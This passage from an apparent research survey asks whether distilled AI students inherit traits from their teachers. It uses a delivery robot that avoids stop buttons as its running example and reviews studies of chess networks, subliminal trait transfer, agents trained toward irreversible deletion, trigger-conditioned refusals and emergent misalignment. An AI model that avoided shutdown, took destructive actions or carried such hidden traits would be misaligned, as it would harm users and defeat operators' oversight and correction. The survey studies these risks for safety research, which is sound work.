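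KataGo lost while still using search, so the removal of search can't explain the loss. In self-play, a program mainly meets positions that its own style leads to, so its evaluations of other positions are based on little data. A search that relies on those evaluations inherits their errors. The follow-up also suggests that adding one kind of missing position to the training data may not teach a network the principle behind it. Similarly, training the robot on examples of complying with one stop button may not teach it to comply with a radio cut-off.

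### A distilled planner in larger buildings

A robot experiment from late 2026 comes much closer to the delivery example. In *Deploying Physically and Epistemically Compliant Agents by Distilling Belief-Space Task and Motion Planners*, Christoffersen, Ma and colleagues (2026) worked with a simulated robot that must find a hint hidden in one of several places on a floor plan. The hint indicates which of three markers to approach, and the robot makes its final guess at the marker it chooses. It fails if it hits a wall, guesses before finding the hint, or picks the wrong marker.

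The teacher is a belief-space planner, which plans over probabilities because it does not know the true state of the world. It assigns a probability to each place the hint could be, plans as if the hint were in the most likely place, and replans if it isn't there. The student gets two images, a close-up and a map, and must choose its moves based on what it has observed so far. In one version of the task the hint appears in the images as a coloured shape, and in the other the student receives it as a written command.

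Distillation ran into a version of the rarity problem. At most steps the planner simply continues its current task, so a student can earn a low average loss by always continuing. The researchers' loss for each run is

L = α · (average loss over all steps) + β · (average loss over steps where the task changes)

with both weights set to 1. If a run has 200 steps and 4 task changes, each change counts 51 times as much as it would in a plain average. The same device could give weight to shutdown situations, provided the records contain some.

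The researchers also added the student's own successful runs to the training data if they were at most about 10% longer than the planner's, and otherwise added the planner's run. The resulting student succeeded more than 90% of the time, while agents trained by reinforcement learning alone succeeded at most 5% of the time, even with more training.

All the training floor plans had three to six rooms. On larger plans, the student trained on written hints succeeded in 80% of runs with 8 rooms, 50% with 12 and 36% with 18 (50 runs for each size). The paper's abstract gives a success rate of more than 75% on floor plans with more rooms than in training, but this is true only of the 8-room plans. The student also succeeded in more than 60% of runs with deliberately vague hints, such as a description of a triangle as a capital A without its crossbar.

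Some decline is expected because a larger building gives the robot more chances to fail. If the risk in each room were independent, the failure rate would be about 3% per room in buildings with 8 rooms and between 5% and 6% in those with 12 or 18. The student therefore seems to fail more often per room once buildings are well outside its training range, but the rate then seems to hold steady. This is a rough calculation from small samples, and the researchers trained each method only once, so another training run might give different figures.

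The success rates on the larger floor plans don't establish that the student reliably follows its rules in new settings, although Christoffersen and colleagues take the results as evidence that it does. The rates count a robot that never finds the hint as a failure, even though it has broken no rule, along with a robot that guesses early and so breaks the rule the planner was built to follow. With 18 rooms, 64% of runs failed, and either kind of failure could account for most of them.

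The student learned to gather information before acting, which is useful for many goals. But it always needed the hint, so looking for it first was always correct. To test whether the student had learned a fixed habit or had learned to work out when it needed the hint, the researchers could tell it the right marker at the start and see if it still looked for the hint.

### Finding future moves inside Leela

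A student's playing results cannot show whether it looks ahead, because good intuition might produce the same moves. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, therefore looked inside a Leela network. The network learned from the search results of an earlier Leela model, so it is a distilled student in the strict sense. It has 15 layers and holds a separate set of numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares.

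The researchers wanted to know whether Leela, while choosing a move, also represents the player's move after the opponent's reply, which they call the third move. They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not.

One of their methods is activation patching. They run the network on a puzzle, then on an altered copy in which a different move is best, for example because one piece has moved. They then rerun the original puzzle, but replace the activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered copy. If the probability of the correct move drops sharply, the activations for that square held information the network was using. They chose alterations that changed Leela's answer but barely affected the weaker network, so that the test would not pick up simple rules of thumb.

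They measured the effect in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct move. In layer 10, overwriting the square where the third move would land lowered the log-odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a move from 50% to 13%. For comparison, they took the largest effect among the other squares in each puzzle, excluding the first move's landing square and the altered square. This effect averaged 0.55, enough to take a move from 50% to 37%.

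Information about the third move must reach the decision about the first. Jenner and colleagues found an attention head, a component that passes information between squares, that often links the squares where the two moves land. They set the strength of this link to zero, changing one of about 1.5 million such numbers. In more than 10% of puzzles, this lowered the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5.

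Their other method, probing, tests whether the activations contain a particular fact. A probe is a small separate model that researchers train to read the fact off. To predict where the third move lands, theirs takes the landing square x of the first move and gives every square y a probability proportional to

exp(h_yᵀ Uᵀ V h_x)

where h_x and h_y are the activations for the two squares, and U and V are matrices that the probe learns. The prediction was right 92% of the time. The same kind of probe on an untrained copy of Leela was right 15% of the time, so the probe was not doing all the work itself.

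A probe can find information that the network holds but never uses, and patching tests whether the network uses that information. Together, their results are good evidence that Leela looks ahead in at least some positions. However, Jenner and colleagues used only 2.5% of the original puzzle set, and they picked those puzzles because they seemed likely to require look-ahead. They also did not test whether Leela compares several lines of play, as a search would.

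### Look-ahead that varies by position

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examined how Leela handles alternative lines, using 609 puzzles in which it favored two good moves about equally. Overwriting the square of a later move in one line often made Leela more likely to start the other line, as would be expected if the network compared the two.

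He also sorted puzzles by which moves land on the same square, and the results varied a great deal. The attention head from the earlier study matters most when the opponent captures on the square the player just moved to and the player then moves somewhere else. It matters much less when all three moves land on different squares. The head also matters more when the line ends in checkmate, while another head is more active in positions without checkmate. The evidence extends to the seventh move, but the probe's accuracy is low by then.

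The network seems to apply similar mechanisms to the third, fifth and seventh moves, which suggests it has learned something more general than memorised positions. But Cruz says he cannot tell whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

In the delivery robot example, a student that plans could predict that an unfamiliar hazard, such as a radio cut-off, will halt it and work out a way round. A student that matches patterns might look several turns ahead around stop buttons but not at all around a cut-off. Cruz proposes testing whether look-ahead carries over to chess positions unlike the training data or to chess with changed rules, which would help distinguish the two.

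A network may not need a search-based teacher to learn to look ahead. Bush and colleagues reported in 2025 that an agent trained by model-free reinforcement learning, without search, learned to plan in Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes into place. If so, a student trained on search output may look ahead simply because the task rewards it. Its look-ahead is then weak evidence that it has copied its teacher's procedure, and even weaker evidence that it has copied its teacher's reasons for avoiding shutdown.

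### A safe habit that overrides the look-ahead

A student may compute the right move and still not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied the logit lens to the same Leela network. This technique shows which move the network would choose if its computation stopped after a given layer. In thousands of puzzles, which the researchers call forgotten puzzles, an earlier layer ranked the correct move first but the final output did not.

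They repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on 8,648 forgotten puzzles, and look-ahead seemed to work normally. The probe still found the third move up to 79% of the time, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. The correct move usually involved a sacrifice, but in 68% of cases Leela played a quiet move instead.

The researchers suspected a learned preference for safe play. They measured how much each layer favours moves that protect the player's own king, reduce the opponent's threats, create threats or expose the opponent's king. Early and middle layers favour attack, while later layers increasingly favour safety. To test whether this shift causes the errors, they changed the activations in the second-to-last layer to give less weight to the opponent's threats. Leela then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, Leela with the same change solved 519 more and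 failed 129 that it had solved before.

Leela was trained to match a search, not to solve puzzles, but that search would have solved the forgotten puzzles. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search from Leela's training procedure on each one, it gave an average of 93.1% of its visits to the correct move, so it would have played the sacrifice that Leela's policy rejected. These positions most likely never occurred in training. Leela's own value estimate also rated the correct move above the chosen one in 97% of cases, so the policy was wrong and the value estimate was right. Grupen and colleagues found the reverse in AlphaZero.

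Leela's preference for safe moves is useful overall. Stopping its computation one layer early lowers its rating from 2,268 to 1,670, even though it solves many of the puzzles whose solutions the full network finds and then discards. The full engine also solves these puzzles with enough search.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, describe a similar error in a newer Leela network. White can checkmate in one move with the queen, but the network gives this move 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. They propose, as a possible mechanism, that some of the network's computations give too much weight to defence. This example is a single position.

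The forgotten puzzles are the best evidence so far that distillation can produce a broad protective habit. Leela applies this habit in positions where its teacher would not, like a robot that takes a 90-step detour to avoid a cut-off its planner would have risked. The same network also uses look-ahead, so a real student may combine outcomes that the first section's table lists separately.

The evidence that safety is the cause has limits. The researchers used scoring terms from an old version of Stockfish to represent concepts such as king safety, and changing Leela's preference for some other concepts also improved its results. They ran the causal tests on only one network, and they don't know how that network implements the preference.

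### The missing shutdown experiment

Leela's caution is not evidence of power-seeking. Checkmate loses the game, so guarding the king is part of the task, and the network has no representation of anyone switching off the program that runs it. Even if we treat checkmate as a stand-in for shutdown, the training data differ enormously. King safety matters throughout a chess game, so Leela's training data included millions of positions that showed the consequences of neglecting it. A planner that steers a robot away early from places where people stop robots might encounter someone reaching for the stop button in only one state out of 100,000. The chess result therefore makes it more plausible that a student trained on the planner's records would learn a general habit of taking such detours, since the records are full of them. It gives much less reason to expect a general habit of resisting someone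 who has already reached for the button.

As of late 2026, no published experiment appears to have distilled a shutdown-avoiding planner and then tested the student on unfamiliar forms of shutdown. The chess students' environment has no off switch. Leike and colleagues' test environment includes an interruption that the agent can disable, but they tested reinforcement learning agents in it, not students of a planner.

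The floor-plan study comes closest. It has an explicit planner, a student that acts on raw observations, and test buildings larger than any in training. But it has no stop hazard, and its planner has no reason to avoid being halted. Adding such a hazard to the training buildings would be fairly simple. The researchers would also need to record why each run failed, because runs in which the student gets lost before reaching the hazard provide no evidence of how it responds to shutdown.

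## Which traits of a teacher model pass to its student

Several groups have run an experiment on language models that resembles the missing shutdown test. They give a teacher model a measurable trait, have it produce training data in which the trait does not appear, train a student on the data, and test the student for the trait. For the delivery robot, engineers would take a planner known to avoid stop buttons, record it only in buildings that have none, train a student on the recordings, and test whether the student avoids stop buttons too.

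A student that shows the trait can't have copied particular moves, because the data contained none. The experimenters also need a control student, trained the same way by a teacher without the trait, since almost any extra training changes how a model behaves.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues first showed the effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) describe the main experiment in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. A language model instructed to love owls continued sequences of numbers, and the researchers filtered out anything that referred to owls. They then fine-tuned (further trained) a fresh copy of the same model on this small set of numbers, and the copy also came to prefer owls.

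The effect usually requires the teacher and student to start as copies of the same base model. Cloud and colleagues gave a theoretical reason, which a simplified calculation can illustrate. Let θ₀ be the weights of the base model and θ₀ + δ those of the teacher, so that δ is the change that produced the trait. On an input x, the teacher's outputs differ from the base model's by roughly J(x)δ, where the matrix J(x) describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. If a student starts at θ₀ and takes one small gradient step towards the teacher's outputs (with squared error as the loss), its weights change by

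Δ = α Σ_x J(x)ᵀ J(x) δ

where α sets the size of the step. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

δ · Δ = α Σ_x |J(x) δ|²

which is never negative. Whatever the training inputs are about, the step cannot take the student away from the teacher along δ. The overlap is zero only if the trait makes no difference to the teacher's outputs on any of these inputs. The calculation covers a single step and doesn't guarantee that the student will move far enough to show the trait. It also fails for a student with different starting weights, because the same change can have a different meaning in another network.

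Blank and colleagues looked for the corresponding change inside two open models. They averaged the difference between a model's activations with and without the instruction to get a direction called a steering vector. When they removed this direction from the teacher but kept the instruction, almost none of the preference passed to the student. Training on the numbers had created a closely aligned direction in the student, and adding that direction to the original model reproduced much of the preference. But for four of 16 animals, including raccoons and frogs, adding the steering vector to one of the models did not produce the preference, and the students did not learn it either.

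The push towards a trait also seems consistent across datasets. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) compares students trained on several datasets from one teacher. The part of the weight change that corresponds to the trait is small but nearly identical for every dataset, while the parts that correspond to the tasks are larger and vary.

A teacher and student don't always need to share a base model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that traits can pass between different models if the teacher's prompts cover a broad range of subjects. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found some transfer even through numbers, using small open models called Pythia. When teacher and student shared a base model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any control student, and the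 typical increase over a matched control was 35 percentage points. When the two models differed in both starting weights and the order of training data, 19% of students did so, and the typical increase was less than one point.

These students learned from numbers the teacher wrote. In a second experiment, Tang and colleagues had the student write ordinary text while the teacher supplied its full probabilities for each next word. Students that shared the teacher's base model then had no consistent advantage. The text never mentioned the chosen animal, but the teacher gave animal names higher probabilities than the original model would. Removing those names from the loss sharply reduced the transfer. A teacher's probabilities can therefore reveal a trait that is absent from the text.

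### A teacher that prefers to delete

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, tested whether a student picks up a teacher's tendency to delete things when milder options are available. To make the teacher, they fine-tuned the open model Llama-3.1-8B on 150 tasks in which deletion was the right answer, such as dealing with an account that posts spam. The teacher then wrote 400 short plans for safe tasks such as reading files and preparing reports. Its available tools included destructive ones, though no task called for them. The researchers discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word such as "remove" or "wipe", and fine-tuned a fresh copy of Llama-3.1-8B on the rest.

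The student was tested on 100 ambiguous tasks, such as handling a suspicious file, which it could delete, archive or flag for review. Its first substantive action was destructive in 35.5% of 1,500 trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model.

Part of this increase did not come from the teacher's preference. Dang and colleagues trained a random control, whose teacher had learned unrelated harmless tasks, and a format-matched control, whose teacher had learned the same 150 tasks with every destructive tool replaced by a reversible one. Both controls acted destructively more often than the original model. All the fine-tuned teachers wrote very short plans that committed to an action at once, and the researchers think the students copied this habit and so sometimes committed to deletion.

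They therefore built a second environment, in which the student could look up files and policies before acting and its actions changed the simulated system.

| Student | Destructive first action, single turn | Destructive first action, several turns | Episodes ending in destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no distillation | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Random control | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
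| Format-matched control | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the deletion teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

When the students could investigate, both controls took a destructive first action about as rarely as the original model. The student whose teacher preferred deletion did so 20 percentage points more often than the format-matched control. This difference is the best measure of what the teacher's preference contributed. A third of that student's episodes ended with something irreversibly destroyed.

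The single-turn result also held, to varying degrees, for other pairs of models:

| Teacher | Student | Student's rate before training | Average after training | Separate training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Llama 8B | 1.2% | 35.5% | 59.8%, 8.8%, 37.8% |
| Llama 8B | Llama 3B | 3.6% | 16.6% | 28.0%, 21.8%, 0.0% |
| Llama 8B | Qwen 7B | 16.2% | 25.5% | 35.4%, 3.6%, 37.4% |
| Llama 3B | Llama 3B | 3.6% | 10.7% | 16.0%, 2.2%, 14.0% |
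| Llama 3B | Llama 8B | 1.2% | 16.0% | 22.6%, 5.2%, 20.2% |
| Qwen 14B | Qwen 14B | 3.8% | 33.1% | All above 3.8% |
| Qwen 32B | Qwen 32B | 6.6% | 22.8% | All above 6.6% |

The Qwen 7B student comes from a different model family than its teacher, and one of its three runs ended well below where it started. Size makes no clear difference. The runs within each row differ only in their random seeds, yet their results vary widely. In the first row, the standard error of the average is about 15 points, so 35.5% is a rough figure. Another model checked the filtered plans and removed one that the keyword filter had missed. After retraining, the student at 8.8% rose to 27.8%. Removing a destructive plan should not make a student more destructive, so much of that change is probably due to chance.

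Dang and colleagues could not find out what carried the preference. The surviving plans of the deletion teacher used milder actions than those of the format-matched teacher, so a student that copied the visible choices would have become more cautious. The filter itself may be responsible. In the three Llama 8B runs it kept 64, 245 and 127 of the 400 plans, and deletion was most common in the run where it had removed the most. The student might have learned something from which tasks were missing, or the teachers with the strongest preference might have both lost more plans to the filter and passed on more of the preference. The filter kept most of the plans of the two largest teachers, and their students still acquired the preference, so heavy filtering can't be the whole explanation.

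Results from two other settings are weaker. A teacher that always used one particular command to change file permissions raised its student's use of that command from 5% to 30%, but this was measured in a single pass through 20 tasks. On TerminalBench, a collection of realistic command-line tasks, a student's first choice of permission setting was unsafe in 2 of 26 tasks, compared with none for the original model. The researchers say they can't distinguish this difference from noise.

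When the instructions forbade destruction, most students in the main setting obeyed, taking destructive actions in 0 to 3% of trials in nearly every case. The preference had changed their default behavior when a task was unclear, but an explicit instruction usually overrode it. A delivery robot with such a default might avoid stop buttons but still power down when a technician tells it to.

### Broad traits and rare conditional ones

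Dang and colleagues also trained a teacher to act destructively only when a certain phrase appeared. The teacher partly learned to do this, but its students did not, and their rates of destructive action stayed within one percentage point of the original model's. The researchers caution that this teacher's destructive behavior was weaker to begin with.

Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, compared the two kinds of trait more systematically. Some teachers had trained on questions from two science tests, GPQA and ARC-Challenge, and so had broad relevant knowledge. Others had learned to refuse any request containing a rare trigger and to answer normally otherwise, and they refused at least 98.5% of requests with the trigger. The students trained on either number sequences or answers to everyday questions, using either the sampled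 text or soft targets, which are the teacher's probabilities for each possible next word.

| Training data | Average change on GPQA | Average change on ARC-Challenge | Refusals with a trigger present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, sampled text | +3.2 points | +2.4 points | 2.1% |
| Numbers, soft targets | +1.9 points | +1.9 points | 9.9% |
| Answers, sampled text | +4.8 points | +3.2 points | 1.3% |
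| Answers, soft targets | +4.8 points | +2.5 points | 31.0% |

Models that had no distillation refused 2.2% of requests with a trigger. Students trained on sampled text refused an average of about 1% of requests with the most easily transferred of the four triggers, so sampled text passed on essentially nothing. One student trained on soft targets refused 85.5% of requests with that trigger and between 41.5% and 46% with each of the other three.

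The science results are less secure than they look in the table. One small student gained 3.5 points on GPQA from its teacher's numbers and 2.0 points from the numbers of a teacher that had never trained on the test, a difference of three questions out of 198. The same comparison on ARC-Challenge shows a difference of 8.9 points, which is much stronger evidence. The larger of the two Gemma students already scored 89% on ARC-Challenge, so it had little room to improve. Mansurov and colleagues also trained most of their students only once, and Dang and colleagues found that results vary between seeds, which is a reason for caution about any single cell in the table. The contrast in refusals is less likely to be due to chance because it recurs across four triggers and four students.

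Mansurov and colleagues explain the contrast by how often a trait affects the teacher's output. Broad knowledge changes the teacher's output probabilities at many points in any text, whereas a conditional refusal changes them only when its trigger is present. If no training input contains the trigger, J(x)δ in the calculation above would be zero for every input, and training would not move the student towards the teacher.

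This explains why sampled text failed, but taken literally it would also rule out soft targets. The refusal must therefore have left some trace in the teachers' probabilities even without the trigger. One sign of this is that the Qwen teacher refused 5.5% of requests with no trigger, compared with 0.5% for the original model. The student that reached 85.5% refused only 4% of requests with no trigger, so it had learned to refuse in response to the trigger rather than becoming reluctant to answer in general.

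Soft targets can carry such traces much more efficiently than sampled text. If a teacher samples text from its own probabilities, that text pushes the student in the same direction on average as soft targets would, but with far more noise. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of some opening word from 0.01% to 0.05%. In 3,000 sampled answers, the expected number that open with that word rises from 0.3 to 1.5, which is hardly enough to learn from. With soft targets, the fivefold increase appears at the start of all 3,000 answers.

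### The teacher's share and the data's share

Sampled text and soft targets are two of many ways to distil a model. Czarnecki, Pascanu and colleagues (2019) warned in *Distilling Policy Distillation* that subtle differences between methods for distilling reinforcement learning policies can drastically change what the student optimises.

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, compared three ways of training students from the same teachers. The teachers were copies of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on one kind of harmful answer, such as bad medical advice, which made them give harmful answers more widely, an effect called emergent misalignment. The students started from the original model and trained on harmless prompts. One group trained on text sampled from the teacher, and another on the teacher's full probabilities for that text, after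 a filter had removed any harmful answers. A third group wrote their own answers, and the teacher only supplied its probabilities for the words they chose. This third method, called on-policy distillation, is like DAgger in that it trains the student on situations the student itself produces.

The original model gave coherent but harmful answers in 6.7% of cases, and the teachers did in 83.3%. The students' rates were 57.6% with sampled text, 71.5% with full probabilities, and 67.2% with on-policy distillation. When the prompts were mathematics problems, the rates for all three methods were between about 25% and 32%, even though the students saw more than six times as many examples. In a separate test of on-policy distillation, removing the student's own harmful answers before each update did not reduce the transfer.

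Distillation with soft targets lets one model write the text and another supply the probabilities, so Askin and colleagues could also separate the teacher's effect from that of the data. They used two copies of a larger model, one made harmful in medical tutoring and the other in summarising sports. Students supervised by the medical teacher were harmful in 52.8% of cases when trained on its own text and 51.7% when trained on the sports model's text. For students of the sports teacher, the rates were 16.4% on its own text and 12.8% on the medical model's. The kinds of question on which students were most harmful also depended on which teacher they had. The researchers conclude that the teacher determines where a trait appears and the data determine how much of it passes. Training with an aligned teacher brought harmful students back to nearly the original level of harm under all three methods.

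All these students shared a base model with their teachers. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) used students whose base models differed from their teachers', and training data closer to ordinary practice. They made two versions of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. One tended to accept a risk of harming people to achieve an operational goal, and the other tended to avoid such risks. Both answered the same science and reasoning questions, and the researchers kept only correct answers to questions that all their versions could solve. They then trained three smaller models on those answers.

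In tests where a model had to choose between its goal and people's safety, students of the risk-avoiding teacher avoided harm more often for all three smaller models. The rates were 58.7% versus 31.0% for Qwen2.5-7B and 51.5% versus 28.1% for Granite-4.1-8B, a model from another company. Tang and Yen call this effect imprinting. It was weaker and less consistent when the teachers came from a different model, Mistral-Small, and the Granite students then differed little. On two tests of whether models comply with harmful requests, the students did not rank consistently by teacher. The teachers therefore passed on a fairly specific tendency in weighing goals against harm, without making the students safer or less safe in general.

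Much of this tendency passed to the students through a small number of words. At about 2% of positions in the answers, the two teachers would have chosen different next words. When Tang and Yen left these positions out of the loss, the gap between the two students shrank by 64% for Granite and 28% for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with leaving out the same number of positions at random. A gap remained after a third model paraphrased the answers, and also after further training on people's preferences between safe and unsafe answers. That training made all the students avoid harm more often, but students of the risk-accepting teacher still did so less often than students of the original Qwen3-32B.

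### From language models to a planner

Whether soft targets pass on a teacher's rare tendencies depends on how the teacher produces them. Fine-tuning a language model on deletion changes weights that it also uses for other things, and this can leave traces in its plans for writing reports. A planner's soft targets are its visit counts, and its penalty for being halted affects them only where a simulated path ends in a halt. In a building where nothing can halt the robot, two planners that differ only in this penalty would produce identical visit counts, and therefore identical students, so subliminal learning of the penalty is impossible there.

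This holds for a planner that relies on simulation alone. AlphaGo Zero's search also uses a network's priors and evaluations. If earlier rounds have trained the network to avoid stop buttons, its priors may have shifted slightly in unrelated states too, and the visit counts will reflect some of that shift. This matters little within the training loop, because the network that learns from the counts already avoids stop buttons. It could matter if engineers used the records to train a new network, hoping it would not learn the avoidance.

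When engineers distil skills back into the original pretrained model, as Redwood Research suggested, the teacher and student share a base model, and traits pass through filtered data most reliably when they do. Dang and colleagues' results therefore give direct reason to doubt that choosing trajectories is enough when the teacher is a trained network. Filtering might work better than intended when the teacher is a pure planner. If engineers discard every run with a detour round a button, the only runs left that pass buttons are those where a press was so unlikely that the planner went straight through. A student trained on these runs would learn that walking past stop buttons is normal.

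The distinction between broad and conditional traits is easier to apply. The planner's early detours change its recommended moves in many ordinary states, much as broad knowledge changes many words. Open resistance appears only in rare confrontations, like a refusal that depends on a rare trigger. If the language-model results are a guide, a student will pick up the detours easily but hardly any of the resistance, unless the soft targets come from states whose search trees contain confrontations. But the detours are visible in the data, so learning them is ordinary imitation, and the experiments with hidden traits add little evidence that it will happen.

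The shutdown question is also slightly different from the one these experiments test, which is whether a student resembles its teacher. A student with a general habit of staying in operation would differ from its teacher by taking the 90-step detour.

Neither deletion nor refusal is power-seeking, and deletion closes off options. The closest example of an option-preserving habit comes from one of Dang and colleagues' controls, a student whose teacher had learned to prefer reversible actions. Even on 20 tasks where deletion was the correct response, this student took a reversible action in 82.7% of trials, compared with 1.0% for the original model. But its teacher had learned the habit on tasks that called for deletion, and the filter had left reversible actions in the data, so the student may simply have copied them. Its reversible actions also preserved other people's files and accounts,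 which had no bearing on whether the model itself could keep running.

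## When narrow demonstrations produce broad habits

Askin and colleagues first had to make their teacher models harmful, and training them on a few thousand examples of one kind of bad answer was enough. A model that gave bad medical advice but otherwise behaved normally would have fitted those examples equally well. Similarly, the delivery robot's records fit both a rule about one kind of stop button and a general habit of staying in operation. Experiments on language models give some idea of when training on narrow examples produces a general habit.

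### Insecure code and unrelated questions

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026) describes the experiment that started this line of research. Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no comment or explanation. On new programming requests, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as that AIs should enslave humans. On eight selected questions, including what it would do as ruler of the world, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The newer GPT-4.1 reached about 50%, while weaker models hardly showed the effect.

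Models trained the same way on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did models trained to comply with harmful requests. The most informative control used the same insecure code but had the user explicitly ask for security flaws, for instance for teaching, and the broad misalignment did not appear. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model generalises from the apparent intent behind the replies as well as their content.

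The 20% figure depends on the choice of questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original researchers picked the eight questions afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. On 48 questions registered in advance, the rate was 6%.

Whether narrow demonstrations produce a broad habit also depends on how closely the test resembles the training data. When Betley and colleagues asked for answers as Python code, every model trained on insecure code gave more misaligned answers, including models that had given none to the plain questions. They found a similar effect with a dataset of 14,927 number sequences that GPT-4o wrote after being told to be evil and misaligned. A model trained on the numbers without that instruction gave misaligned answers most often when the questions imitated the format of the training data. The habit covers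 many subjects, but familiar cues make it stronger, as shard theory would predict.

Askin and colleagues separated two ways a test can differ from the training data, by topic and by task. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on harmful answers from one topic (medicine, finance or sport) and one task (advice, tutoring, critique or summarising) at a time. Harmfulness spread readily to other topics but less readily to other tasks. For the delivery robot, a new building is like a new topic, whereas a technician asking it to power down is closer to a new task. If the pattern carries over, a habit learned from choosing routes would spread more easily to new buildings than to shutdown requests.

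None of this is yet evidence of an instrumental heuristic. Betley and colleagues describe emergent misalignment as diffuse harmful behaviour that serves no particular goal, and distinguish it from goal misgeneralisation. OpenAI's follow-up, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), does not count the mere wish for more power as misaligned. A model could therefore score high on these tests without seeking power, or score low while seeking it. The training data also affect which behaviours appear. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight behaviours separately in eight open models trained on 13 datasets,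 and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could differ greatly in what they did wrong.

### Why a general change can be easier to learn

Soligo and colleagues (2026) asked why models become harmful in general when they could confine the harm to the training topic. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo's team compared the general and narrow solutions on measures of efficiency and stability, and found the general one much easier to reach.

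The earlier toy model, in which a student learns from a local cue and a shared feature, also shows one way in which a general solution can be more efficient. Here the shared feature is something like a tendency to speak as a malicious character, present with strength a on every prompt. The local cue has strength 1 and is present only on programming prompts, the only kind in the training data. Training raises the log-odds of a harmful answer on those prompts. On an unrelated prompt only the general feature acts, so the share of the increase that carries over is

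a² / (1 + a²)

or 90% if a is 3 and about 8% if a is 0.3. A purely narrow solution, which relies on the local cue alone, fits the training data equally well. But the weights have to move √(1 + a²) times as far to reach it, which is 3.2 times as far for a = 3 and only 4% further for a = 0.3. Training therefore spreads a behaviour widely if the network already has a strong general feature that produces it.

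In this calculation, engineers could force the narrow solution by adding unrelated prompts with their original answers. The log-odds would then have to stay at zero on those prompts, which rules out the general feature. Engineers could also block the general feature during training. Schreiber and Goldstein cite Casademunt and colleagues, who took a similar approach. They identified misaligned concepts inside two models and reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold, but people must interpret each model's features to use this method. A third approach, inoculation prompting, modifies the training data. It lowered the rate in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to about 3%, but well-chosen prompts could bring back much of the behaviour.

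Zhang and colleagues tried to find a narrow solution without any such help. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice under several learning-rate schedules, some of which repeatedly lowered and raised the rate, which might move a network from one solution to another. They then looked for pairs of runs in which one fit the training data better than the other and was also better aligned elsewhere. The largest difference shrank as they increased the number of evaluation samples, so it was probably noise. This result, from one model and one dataset, suggests that ordinary training seldom reaches a narrow solution by luck, though one may still exist.

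### What pretraining supplies

The result of the calculation depends on a, the strength of a general feature that exists before fine-tuning begins. A language model's training data includes a great deal of text about villains, liars and people who cling to power. On this explanation, a narrow dataset brings out something the model already contains.

Wang and colleagues looked for features that influence misalignment using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activations down into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They trained it on GPT-4o's activations on pretraining text, so the features predate the fine-tuning. Of 2.1 million features, they examined the 1,000 whose activity rose most in models trained on incorrect advice, and kept the ten with the strongest influence on misalignment. The most influential, which they call the toxic persona feature,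 responds in ordinary text to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activations made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models' activations suppressed their misalignment. They think that fine-tuning strengthens such a character because it makes the bad training answers more probable, and that this also brings out the rest of the character's behaviour.

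Two other results fit this explanation. Wang and colleagues trained the reasoning model o3-mini by reinforcement learning, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers, and it too became broadly misaligned. A single number per answer carries far less information than a written example, so it is hard to see how it could teach a malicious character from nothing. And Afonin and colleagues, whom Schreiber and Goldstein cite, put examples of bad medical or security advice in the prompt without any training. This produced misaligned answers to other questions in 2% to 17% of cases, although no weight in the model had changed. (With insecure code, the rate was zero.)

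Broad misalignment can't be fully explained by the rival theory that fine-tuning erases the safety training models receive after pretraining. Betley and colleagues found it in a Qwen model that had never received such training, although the model answered everything with code, so they had to pose their questions inside a web application. This makes it harder to tell malicious answers from insecure code. Wang and colleagues got a similar result from a version of GPT-4o that hadn't been trained to refuse harmful requests.

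But some results fit erasure better than they fit a malicious character. Zhang and colleagues trained models on human-written chemistry answers from a question-and-answer website. The most downvoted answers led to broad misalignment, and so, to a lesser degree, did the most upvoted ones. Good chemistry answers seem unlikely to teach a model malice. From a model's activations on a question before fine-tuning, Zhang and colleagues could also predict between 20% and 50% of the variation in how misaligned its answers would be afterward. At least half of the variation therefore has other causes, including the fine-tuning data.

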